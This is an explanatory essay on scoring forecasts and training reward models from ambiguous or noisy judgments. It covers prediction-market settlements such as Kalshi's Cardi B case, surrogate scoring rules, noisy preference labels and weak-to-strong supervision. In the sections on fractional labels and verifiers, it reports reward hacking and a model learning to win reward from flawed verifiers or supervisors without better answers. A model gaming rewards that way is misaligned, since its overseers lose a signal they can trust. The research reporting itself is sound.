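You can tell them apart by how each would respond to more evidence. A good judge's credence would move towards 0 or 1. The share would settle at the proportion of all possible reviewers who would approve. The degree of truth would stay the same, since it describes a borderline case that everybody may already fully understand.

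Judges could settle the memo question at very different percentages. Suppose a judge knows the reviewers' error rates, thinks they err independently, and starts at 50%. Seven approvals and three rejections are about 340 times as likely for a sound memo as for an unsound one, so the judge's credence should be about 0.997. At that settlement A wins again, by 0.012 to 0.091. Another judge might decide that a memo with a good argument and one bad cost estimate is 0.8 sound, however the reviewers voted. At 0.8, A and B tie. If the organiser announces only that the question "may resolve to a percentage", either result is possible.

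Settling at a probability looks like the best of the three for learning about the memo itself, but it works only if the judge is well informed. Forecasters can report their own belief if they expect the judge to learn everything they know and weigh it properly, because the judge's probability will then match theirs on average. But a forecaster who has found a mistake that the judge will miss still has to predict the judge's error, just as with a yes-or-no ruling. People supervising an AI system that knows more than they do therefore gain little from stating their verdicts as probabilities.

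### Bets on vague events

Philosophers and logicians have studied the case in which q is a degree of truth. They start from an argument by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If somebody's prices break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can trade with them so that they lose money whatever happens. Prices that nobody can exploit in this way are called coherent.

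The argument assumes that every claim turns out either true or false. Jeff Paris extended the argument to several non-classical logics in 2001, and Peter Milne later applied it to fuzzy and many-valued statements. The natural change is to make the ticket pay in proportion to how true the claim is, so a ticket on a claim that is 0.6 true pays $0.60.

| Result | Probability | Degree to which it is "peace" | Degree to which it is "not peace" |
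|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Interim deal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No deal | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The coherent price is the expected degree of truth. For "peace" it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, and for "not peace" it is 0.4. A trader who pays 0.65 for the first ticket and 0.45 for the second spends $1.10 on a pair that pays $1 in all three cases. The coherent price agrees with the settlement formula, where the best report was also an expectation of q.

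Some rules of probability no longer hold. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "peace and not peace" has the truth value of its less true half. An interim deal makes it 0.4 true, so a ticket on it is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Under de Finetti's original argument, a ticket on a contradiction is worth zero.

Coherence does not require payment in proportion to truth, either. In 1989, Jean-Yves Jaffray analysed bets that the evidence may never fully settle, where bettors collect only what the evidence guarantees. Under that rule, an interim deal would pay nothing on either ticket. The prices would then be 0.3 and 0.2, and their sum of 0.5 would not expose the trader to a sure loss. The 0.6 is also a premise of the argument. A judge still has to decide that an interim deal is 0.6 of a peace and not 0.4, and people who disputed the yes-or-no ruling can dispute that number too.

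### The Cardi B settlement

Kalshi faced this choice after the Super Bowl on February 8, 2026. Traders had bet on who would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show, and the rapper Cardi B appeared on a porch set with other celebrities and danced. Cohen (2026) reports in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* that it was unclear whether she was singing along. Traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market, which covered all possible performers, and more than $10 million into a similar contract on Polymarket.

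Kalshi's rules supported both sides. Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduces a trader's argument for yes, which quotes the rules. Dancing counted under the definition of "performs", but the rules also listed "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" among things that were not performances. The trader argued that the list defined only the noun "performance", which applied to Bad Bunny's show, and not the verb. Trading continued for more than half an hour after the show, and the price moved up and down.

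Kalshi then paused the market and paid out at the last traded price, $0.26 for each yes contract and $0.74 for each no. Kalshi's 2025 rulebook allows this when nobody can determine whether an outcome meets a contract's terms. If the last price is missing or seems unfair, a committee decides the payout, and its decision is final.

Cohen reports that Kalshi returned all the money to its users, which is true of the traders as a group, because each yes contract has a matching no contract and together they paid $1. But Kalshi did not refund each trader's purchase price. Someone who had bought yes at $0.60 lost $0.34 per contract, and someone who had bought it at $0.10 made $0.16.

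One yes holder complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, alleging a breach of the Commodity Exchange Act and seeking $3,700. That would be the shortfall on 5,000 yes contracts that paid $0.26 instead of $1. According to the law firm Steptoe, the commission distanced itself from the dispute, pointing out that it does not write the exchanges' own rulebooks, which they follow.

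Polymarket paid yes holders the full $1. Both platforms had the same footage, so Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, attributes the difference to the contracts and the platforms. Polymarket's rules partly relied on credible news reports, and most major outlets had described Cardi B as performing. Traders who held opposite sides on the two platforms thought they were hedged, but yes on Polymarket plus no on Kalshi paid $1.74, while the reverse pair paid $0.26.

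It is hard to tell which of the three meanings the $0.26 price had. It could have been a credence in a hidden fact, if traders doubted whether Cardi B sang, or a degree of truth, if they doubted whether dancing on a porch is performing. Most likely it was a forecast of Kalshi's decision, because that was what the people still trading after the show wanted to know.

### Why the market's own price is circular

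Suppose traders think there is a chance *a* that the exchange will fall back on the last price. If it rules instead, they give a probability *w* that it will rule yes. A buyer who pays p, and expects the price to stay there, breaks even when

p = ap + (1 − a)w.

As long as *a* is below 1, the only solution is p = w, so the price still tracks the expected ruling. But the reward for correcting a wrong price shrinks as *a* rises. If yes trades at 0.26 and a well-informed trader puts *w* at 0.5, buying earns an expected $0.24 per contract when a ruling is certain, but only $0.024 when there is a 90% chance of settling at the last price. If *a* is 1, every price solves the equation. Traders who all expect 0.26 will then pay 0.26 and receive 0.26, regardless of what Cardi B did.

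Settling at the last price therefore rewards people for predicting or moving the price. Someone who already holds 100,000 yes contracts can buy everything on offer up to $0.40 just before trading stops. The old contracts are then worth $14,000 more than at $0.26, and each new one pays at least what it cost. Reeves describes a similar trick with a question about whether the author would enjoy a headset. If the author will skip the purchase when the price is low, and then settle the question at the market price, a trader with enough money can push the price to 1% and profit when the question settles there. Reeves doubts that many people would risk this, because the author might buy the headset anyway and love it.

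Kalshi's traders could not know exactly when the pause would come, which made this kind of manipulation harder. As Event Horizon concedes, Kalshi had no good option because the rules contradicted each other. Settling at the last price was at least quick, and the company did not have to invent a number. Economists have designed markets that settle on their own last forecast and still give traders a reason to be honest, but those designs need safeguards that are missing when a market is paused suddenly.

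Kalshi settled a market at a price again three weeks later, this time an Iran market whose rules had a special provision for a death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the contract had about $21.7 million in trading, and that Kalshi settled it at the last price before the death. On March 2, the company filed an amendment to make this the explicit rule whenever the main subject of a contract dies. Nobody disputed what had happened in this case. Kalshi used the earlier price to keep the death itself from changing the payout.

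### Partial credit and excuses

Long before these markets existed, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had to decide how much partial credit to give. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and many who turned out to be wrong objected to the scoring. Some disputed what had happened. Others said the predicted event had almost occurred, or would still occur a little later.

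Tetlock recalculated the scores to test whether the book's main comparison would survive these objections. He had found that experts who explained most events with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, forecast worse than the more eclectic foxes. His controversy adjustments rescored forecasts under the experts' own readings of disputed outcomes. His fuzzy-set adjustments gave partial credit to forecasts that were arguably close, much as a judge would by settling at a q above 0 for something that did not happen. The adjustments narrowed the gap between the two groups, but closing it took assumptions that were very generous to the hedgehogs.

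Forecasters tend to ask for partial credit only when they were wrong. Tetlock found that few experts who had been right volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, every yes settles at 1, and every no settles at 0.25 because somebody can argue that it came close. The expected settlement is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, so the forecaster's best report is 70% even though the event's probability is still 60%.

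Partial credit after a miss helps the most confident forecasters most. A quarter credit improves the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.61 for someone who said 0.9, but only from 0.36 to 0.31 for someone who said 0.6. Hedgehogs tended to make more extreme forecasts, so they had more to gain from partial credit even if their excuses were no better than anyone else's.

Partial credit is fairer if narrow successes lose as much as narrow failures gain, and if whoever sets q does not know the forecasts. Similarly, Reeves suggests that annulment may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whichever way the question turned out. The alien question fails this test because only losing gave its author a reason to find ambiguity.

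### Fractional labels in reward models

Developers can use the settlement formula to train reward models. If a fraction q of raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and Δ is the model's reward for *a* minus its reward for *b*, they minimise

−[q log σ(Δ) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ))].

This is the log score for a settlement at q, with the sign reversed. It is lowest when σ(Δ) = q, which is also the target when training on each rater's vote separately. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each option, which is the case q = 0.5 and pulls the gap in reward towards zero.

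In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared fractional and majority labels on four collections of preference data. They counted a tie as half a vote for each answer and discarded comparisons that split evenly, so the most contested cases are missing. The labels in one collection, PersonalLLM, came from ten reward models instead of people. These are the results for their smallest model, with one billion parameters, on RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair counts as correct.

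| Training data | Accuracy, fractional labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, fractional labels | Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Neither kind of label reliably makes the model better at picking the right answer. Fractional labels usually give better probabilities, probably because they keep the gaps in reward small and so make the model's mistakes less confident. On a second test, based on human preferences, accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and fractional labels had the better Brier score for all four collections, although the difference for HelpSteer2 was only 0.0001. The pattern also depends on model size. With MultiPref, majority labels gave the better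 Brier score on RewardBench at three billion parameters, but fractional labels did at eight billion.

Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model, and graded its answers with a larger reward model. The language model soon got worse when trained against the reward model that used majority labels. They attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the language model learned to earn reward without giving better answers. They do not report the same decline for fractional labels. The grader was itself trained on preference data, so its grades measure agreement with another model and are only indirect evidence of quality.

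A few raters give only a rough estimate of the fraction used to settle a question. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use the squared gap between the predicted and actual share of raters who prefer an answer. They show that the error measured on a dataset is a biased estimate of the error against the whole population of raters. If the true share is 0.7, sampling n raters adds 0.21/n to the average squared gap, so even a perfect prediction would appear to have an average error of 0.07 with three raters and 0.021 with ten.

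A model judge can also supply the probability. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get it: averaging repeated verdicts, asking the judge for a numerical score, or reading the probabilities it gives to each possible verdict. None of these is the share of people who chose a verdict. Averaging one model's verdicts measures how consistent that model is, so a model that always makes the same mistake would produce a label of 1 for the wrong verdict.

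A vote share is also an unreliable guide to how much better one answer is. All ten raters may prefer *a* only slightly, which still gives q = 1 and a large gap in reward, while raters who split six to four may feel strongly on both sides. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement between raters as a noisy sign of how strong a preference is, and uses it only to rank comparisons within groups of similar comparisons.

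Fractional labels can do harm when there is a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes reward models that grade individual steps of a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a model complete the solution eight times from that point. They compared using the fraction of successful attempts as the label with using a yes-or-no label. Yes-or-no labels performed about as well as fractions before the researchers filtered out unreliable examples, and substantially better afterward. The researchers attribute this to each step being either correct or not. With fractional labels, a correct step is labeled only 0.625 if three of the eight attempts fail.

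## Treat each judgment as a noisy reading of a hidden fact

An organiser can assume that the memo, like a step in a mathematical solution, is either sound or unsound, and that reviewers sometimes misjudge it. The seven-to-three split is then a measurement with some error. If the organiser knows or can learn how often reviewers err, they can remove the effect of those errors from the score on average, much as someone whose thermometer reads two degrees high subtracts two degrees. They can then grade forecasters A and B on whether the memo is sound.

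A forecaster who is 90% sure of the memo could then report 0.9 without working out how the reviewers will vote. The method only makes sense if there is a true answer for the reviewers to misread, and it assumes that their errors are independent. It also assumes that their error rates stay the same from one memo to the next, which causes most of the problems when developers apply the method to AI training.

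### From ten reviews to one probability

The credence of 0.997 that an informed judge would reach about the memo comes from multiplying odds. Reviewers approve 70% of sound memos and 20% of unsound ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that the memo is sound by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Starting from even odds, seven approvals and three rejections give

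3.5⁷ × 0.375³ ≈ 339,

or a probability of 339/340. Seven approvals may look lukewarm, but that is the number a sound memo gets on average, while an unsound one averages two. Five approvals would still give a probability of 0.80, and four would give 0.29.

An organiser could settle the question at this probability, but the choice of even starting odds would then affect what forecasters report. Suppose only one reviewer reads the memo. The settlement is 0.78 after a yes and 0.27 after a no. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the memo is sound expects a yes with probability 0.65, and so expects a settlement of about 0.60. The forecaster scores best on average by reporting that figure instead of 0.9. More reviews weaken this pull towards the starting odds, and a different scoring formula removes it.

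### Learning the error rates from agreement

Organisers rarely know e0 and e1 in advance. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them when several judges assess the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. Their example was a group of doctors assessing patients. Applied to a large pile of memos with overlapping reviews, the method works like this:

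1. Guess how likely each memo is to be sound, for instance from the share of its reviewers who approved it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and work out how often each reviewer approved unsound memos and rejected sound ones. A memo with a guess of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a sound memo and 0.2 of an unsound one.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate each memo's probability, so that a reliable reviewer's vote moves it further than a careless reviewer's vote. Update the overall share of sound memos too.
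4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

No round makes the recorded reviews less likely under the model. The procedure can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting guesses matter.

The same reviews can be used to estimate both the hidden facts and the reviewers' error rates, although this seems circular. It can work because reviewers agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose 60% of memos are sound and every reviewer has the error rates above. One reviewer then approves 50% of memos, two reviewers both approve 31%, and three all approve 20.9%. If each reviewer approved half the memos at random, the last two figures would be 25% and 12.5%. In the model, the extra agreement can only come from the hidden fact.

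Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show that these three figures are enough to recover the error rates. Call them α, β and γ, and let π be the share of memos that are sound. Then

α = π(1 − e1) + (1 − π)e0

β = π(1 − e1)² + (1 − π)e0²

γ = π(1 − e1)³ + (1 − π)e0³.

The two approval rates, 1 − e1 for sound memos and e0 for unsound ones, add up to (γ − αβ)/(β − α²) and have the product (αγ − β²)/(β − α²). Here the sum is 0.054/0.06 = 0.9 and the product is 0.0084/0.06 = 0.14, so the rates must be 0.7 and 0.2. Since reviewers approve half of all memos, π must be 0.6. Agreement among four or more reviewers adds no new information to these equations.

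Three reviewers are also the minimum if each has their own error rates. They can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each reviewer, plus π. With two reviewers, there would be only three numbers for five unknowns.

However many reviews the organiser collects, the same figures would appear if only 40% of memos were sound and reviewers approved 20% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones. To rule this out, the organiser has to know something from outside the data. Liu and colleagues assume the organiser knows whether more than half the answers are yes. Assuming that reviewers do better than guessing would also work.

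### The surrogate score

Suppose the organiser knows the error rates and has one review. S(p,1) and S(p,0) are again the scores for a yes and a no, but now the yes or no is the hidden fact. The organiser needs a score R(p,1) to award when the reviewer says yes, and a score R(p,0) for a no, that come out right on average whatever the fact is:

(1 − e1)R(p,1) + e1R(p,0) = S(p,1)

e0R(p,1) + (1 − e0)R(p,0) = S(p,0).

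These are two equations in two unknowns, and they have one solution as long as e0 + e1 is not 1:

R(p,1) = [(1 − e0)S(p,1) − e1S(p,0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

R(p,0) = [(1 − e1)S(p,0) − e0S(p,1)] / (1 − e0 − e1).

Liu and colleagues call this a surrogate scoring rule. We can check that it is unbiased by substituting both formulas back into the two equations. In the first, the S(p,0) terms cancel, leaving S(p,1) multiplied by (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e0e1 and divided by 1 − e0 − e1. These two factors are equal, so the result is S(p,1). The second equation works out the same way.

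With the Brier score, the formulas give these results for the memo:

| Forecaster | Score after a yes | Score after a no | Average if the memo is sound | Average if it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | −0.47 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B (0.7) | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The averages are the ordinary Brier scores against the hidden fact, but individual scores can fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1. A gets −0.47 for an approval, which is better than a perfect Brier score. This makes up for the 30% of cases in which a reviewer rejects a sound memo and A gets 1.13, which is worse than the worst Brier score.

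Since the expected surrogate score equals the expected Brier score against the fact, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe about the memo. They don't need to know e0 or e1. The proof requires that, given the fact, the reviewer's mistakes are independent of what the forecaster knows.

A surrogate score is right on average over many memos, but it can be badly wrong for a single memo. The ten actual reviews give averages of exactly 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B only because seven approvals is what a sound memo should get on average. With six approvals, A and B would tie at 0.17, although the probability that the memo is sound would still be 0.97.

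How wrong depends on the error rates. If v is the chance that the reviewer says yes, the variance of the score for a fixed forecast is

v(1 − v)(S(p,1) − S(p,0))² / (1 − e0 − e1)².

The denominator shrinks towards zero as e0 + e1 approaches 1. The next table shows how this affects A's score on sound memos when the two error rates are equal. The last column shows how many independently reviewed memos the organiser needs to reduce the standard error of A's average to 0.05.

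| e0 and e1 | Score after a yes | Score after a no | Standard deviation | Memos needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 36 |
| 0.25 | −0.39 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 192 |
| 0.40 | −1.59 | 2.41 | 1.96 | 1,536 |
| 0.45 | −3.59 | 4.41 | 3.98 | 6,336 |

Reviewers who are right 55% of the time do carry information, but few organisers could afford to extract it this way.

### Tests on real forecasters

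Liu and colleagues do without separate reviewers. To score one forecaster, they pick another at random and draw a yes or no, using that person's forecast as the probability of yes. They treat the result as a noisy reading of the fact and estimate its error rates from how often forecasters agree across many questions. If everybody else always says yes, the estimated error rates are e0 = 1 and e1 = 0. Because these add up to 1, the rule gives a score of zero.

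They tried this on 14 collections of forecasts and quiz answers with known true answers, so they could compare surrogate scores with real ones. The two correlated above 0.8 in nine of the 14, whether they used the Brier score, the log score or a rank-based score. The surrogate scores were about 20% too low. Picking out the best forecasters was harder, and 40% of those whom the surrogate Brier score placed in the top tenth belonged there. The method also needs plenty of data. When they cut the collections to four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and a simpler method that scores people against an adjusted average forecast reached very high correlations more often.

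The earlier paper by Liu and Chen compares estimated error rates with true ones on seven of these collections, and the results are less favorable to the method. For one set of questions about US state capitals, the estimates matched the true rates to two decimal places. But for questions about skin lesions, the method estimated 0.29 for e0 and 0.13 for e1, when the true rates were 0.43 and 0.29. On general knowledge, it estimated 0.31 and 0.35, when the true rates were 0.45 and 0.49. Those participants were barely more accurate than coin tosses, so the correct divisor in the surrogate score was 0.06, but the method would have used 0.34.

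None of the 14 estimated rates was higher than the true rate. Shared mistakes would produce that pattern, because the method treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Even imperfect scores may help identify which forecasters to listen to. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters without using any outcomes and averaged the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. These averages were more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The five scoring methods they used for the ranking, including surrogate scores, showed no statistically significant difference in performance. The gain therefore came from selecting better forecasters rather than from error correction in particular.

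The largest practical trial was Replication Markets, part of a US defence research programme called SCORE. Participants predicted whether about 3,000 published claims in the social sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The programme planned to test only about 5% of the claims, and even those results would take a year to arrive, according to *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020). The organisers used surrogate scores to award prizes every month, and participation rose.

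*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports on the opening round, in which 226 people estimated replication rates for different fields and periods. The forecasts that the team combined using surrogate scores had a correlation of 0.935 with the prices in a separate prediction market, compared with 0.957 for the plain average of the survey answers. A third version, using surrogate Brier scores, had a correlation of 0.963. Its estimate of the overall replication rate was still only 31%, compared with 47% from the market and 49% from the plain average, because correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

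The replication results have since become available. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, Replication Markets predicted outcomes with 78% success on its best measure, and a rival project based on group discussion had 76% success. But *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes the market prices as the project's predictions, so the 78% is probably better evidence for the market than for the surrogate scores.

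### The same correction in machine learning

Liu and colleagues took their formula from machine learning, where Natarajan and colleagues had published it in a 2013 paper on learning from noisy labels. The formula is the same there, with a training loss in place of the score and whoever labelled the data in place of the reviewer. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. But it has the same variance problem as the corrected score, so a few wrong labels can change the model a lot when e0 + e1 is close to 1.

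A less drastic alternative keeps the loss function unchanged and adjusts the prediction. The model estimates the probability p that a memo is sound and converts it to the probability that a reviewer will approve the memo, 0.2 + 0.5p. The developers calculate the loss from this approval probability. A forecaster who knows which judge will decide makes the same conversion. Here the developers build it into training, so they can read off p afterwards.

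Preference data usually come as comparisons, and the simplest kind of noise is a rater who presses the wrong button. Let s be the probability that a careful rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, and let f be the chance that the recorded choice is the opposite of the intended one. The probability that the data show a preference for *a* is then

(1 − f)s + f(1 − s) = (1 − 2f)s + f.

If f is 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.62, while an even split stays at 0.5. The corresponding gaps in reward shrink from 2.20 to 1.05 and from 0.85 to 0.49. But as long as f is below one half, the same option stays the favourite, and stronger preferences still rank above weaker ones. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers in the backflip experiment is this formula with f = 0.05.

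Random flips are therefore a fairly mild problem. They weaken the signal, so it takes more comparisons to detect. They also make the reward model less confident than it should be, but they don't train it to rank worse answers above better ones.

### When the error rate depends on the item

That reassurance no longer holds if some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Suppose answers *a* and *b* are each compared with the same reference answer. Careful raters would prefer *a* to the reference 90% of the time and *b* 70% of the time. But *a* contains a long technical argument, so raters misjudge 40% of its comparisons, while *b* is simple and they misjudge only 10%. In the data, *a* will win 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 58% of its comparisons and *b* will win 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 66%. The reward model will learn to score *b* higher, even though both error rates are below one half. More data would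 only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

Raters can also err in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, phrasing and style among the superficial features that reward models tend to overvalue. If raters favour long answers, they will score those answers too high, and averaging their scores will not remove the error.

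The surrogate score fails in the same way, and worse than scoring against a named judge does. Suppose the organiser still uses e0 = 0.2 for the fluent memo with a buried mistake, which nine reviewers in ten approve. A forecaster who has found the mistake and honestly reports 0 gets 1.60 after a yes and −0.40 after a no, for an average of 1.40. Reporting 1, complete certainty that the memo is sound, gets −0.60 after a yes and 1.40 after a no, for a better average of −0.40. The correction treats so many approvals as possible only for a sound memo, so it pushes this forecaster's best report to 1, compared with 0.9 under the named judge.

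An organiser could estimate separate error rates for fluent memos, technical memos and so on. This works if somebody already knows which features mislead reviewers and has enough memos of each kind. If every memo had its own error rates, some set of rates would fit any pattern of votes, and the organiser could not infer the hidden fact from the data.

### How much noise preference data contain

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets for training reward models.

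| Dataset | Who judged | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

"Flagged" means that a program called Cleanlab marked the label as suspicious. Cleanlab normally trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the remaining labels, and flags those where the model confidently predicts a different label. Nobody checked the 125,334 flagged items to see whether the rater's label or the model's was right, so the 39% figure for HH-RLHF doesn't show how many labels people got wrong. A label can be flagged because the rater made a mistake, because people disagree about the question, or because the model is too weak to detect what the rater noticed.

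Pan and colleagues' setup may also inflate the figures for some datasets. Their reward models grade one answer at a time, whereas the raters of HH-RLHF compared two. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one is labeled "rejected", and the score from a reward model that never sees the better answer is likely to conflict with that label. The low figures may understate the errors. If a model judge always overrates long answers, another model can learn to predict that pattern in its labels, so few of those mistakes would be flagged.

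Pan and colleagues want to train on such data without assuming a single error rate. Their method matches labels to the reward model's predictions for similar answers, but it only has to match a set fraction of the labels, so it drops those that fit worst. In an artificial example with known errors, matching 60% of the data excluded every wrong label. In real data, the method could also drop the label from the one rater in ten who noticed the buried mistake, because that label conflicts with those for similar answers too.

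### Giving reliable raters more weight

Other developers keep track of who gave each label. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid-Skene method to raters who can prefer either answer or call a tie. Each rater gets a table of nine probabilities, one for every combination of true preference and recorded vote, so the model can distinguish a rater who avoids choosing from one who guesses. The method then infers the most probable true preference for each comparison and discards the comparisons it infers to be ties.

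It also gives each comparison a weight in training. Raters who voted for one side or the other count in proportion to their estimated reliability. If a weighted share P of them favours one answer, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 when they are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as s/λ grows, and λ sets how sharply the weight responds to agreement.

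If the raters are equally reliable and λ is 0.5, a unanimous vote has a weight of 0.98, a seven-to-three vote 0.62 and a three-to-two vote 0.53. No comparison can have a weight below 0.5, because tanh(0) is 0. The method is therefore more cautious about reducing the weight of divided votes than its description suggests, and an almost evenly divided panel still has about half as much influence as a unanimous one.

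Huang and colleagues report that training this way beat widely used alternatives. They describe the "true preference" in their model as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, which need not be an objectively correct answer. The arithmetic still treats it as a fact, so a rater with unusual but consistent tastes gets a low reliability score, just as a careless one would.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

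For some tasks, developers replace the rater with a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer. Test programs for software are one example. A verifier can accept wrong answers, because the tests miss a bug, and reject correct ones in an unexpected format. If it does so at known rates, the surrogate formula gives the corrected reward directly. With a true reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

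(accepted − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1),

where "accepted" is 1 or 0. With the memo's error rates, an accepted answer earns 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

This correction has only a modest effect. An uncorrected verifier gives correct answers an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so training already favours correct answers, though the gap is 0.5 instead of 1. Many training methods also compare several answers to the same question and rescale the rewards, which cancels much of the effect of the smaller gap. As long as the error rates are constant, a noisy verifier mostly slows learning.

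However, the verifier's error rates are hard to keep constant during training, because the model keeps producing new kinds of answer that rates measured beforehand don't cover. If the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time and correct answers 70% of the time, the wrong answer gets a higher average reward. The correction widens the gap, giving the wrong answer an average reward of 1.4 and a correct one 1.

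### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People who oversee an AI system more capable than themselves are noisy judges too. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment, weak-to-strong training, in which a small model stands in for the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much the larger model recovered of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with the small model's labels, the larger model has recovered half the gap.

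A student trained only on a supervisor's labels can easily become more accurate than the supervisor if the supervisor's errors are random. Suppose the supervisor labels thousands of memos with error rates e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.3, and half the memos are sound. The supervisor is right 75% of the time. A student that can tell the two kinds of memo apart will learn that sound ones get a yes 70% of the time and unsound ones 20%. If it then answers yes only when the rate of yes labels is above one half, it will always be right.

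If fluent memos reliably fool the supervisor, the student can learn to make the same mistake, and a more capable student may learn it better. Burns and colleagues saw both outcomes. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when they added a term to the loss that favored its own confident answers over the labels. On predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. That task is the closest to judging memos, though its "correct" labels were themselves people's preferences.

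## Score each report against other people's reports

Correcting for reviewers' mistakes assumes that the reviewers reported what they thought. But a reviewer paid a flat fee may have skimmed the memo, or approved it to please its author. Peer prediction pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's. It aims to make careful, honest reporting the best-paid strategy, even if nobody ever learns whether the memo was sound.

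Scoring reports against each other can work because one honest report helps to predict another. In the earlier pool of memos, 60% are sound and each reviewer approves half. If one reviewer approves a memo, the chance that a second will approve it rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the first rejects it, the chance falls to 0.38. An organiser can pay reviewers for this predictive value. Surrogate scoring with another forecaster's report is a similar method, except that it estimates error rates first.

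### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game on it in 2004 to get pictures labelled cheaply. Two randomly paired players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same word. Lehmann illustrates the scheme's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. If a player recognises the species but doubts that their partner will, they do better to type "lynx".

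Reviewers with an unpopular opinion have the same problem. Suppose nine in ten memos by a respected author are sound, and a reviewer with the usual error rates thinks the latest one is unsound. The next reviewer will still approve it with probability 0.59. The first reviewer is therefore more likely to match the next one by approving the memo, and the organiser never hears about the doubt.

Paying people to agree with each other rewards them for guessing what most people will say. Waggoner and Chen showed in 2014 that this can elicit at most what everybody knows that everybody knows. If developers paid raters for matching other raters, a reward model trained on the labels would learn what raters think other raters like.

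### Scoring the forecast behind a report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, kept the comparison with a peer but changed what the organiser compares. Their method works like this:

1. The organiser writes down how common each level of quality is, and how often raters have a good or bad experience at each level.
2. A rater reports a good or a bad experience.
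3. The organiser uses that report to calculate the probability that another rater, the reference rater, will report a good experience.
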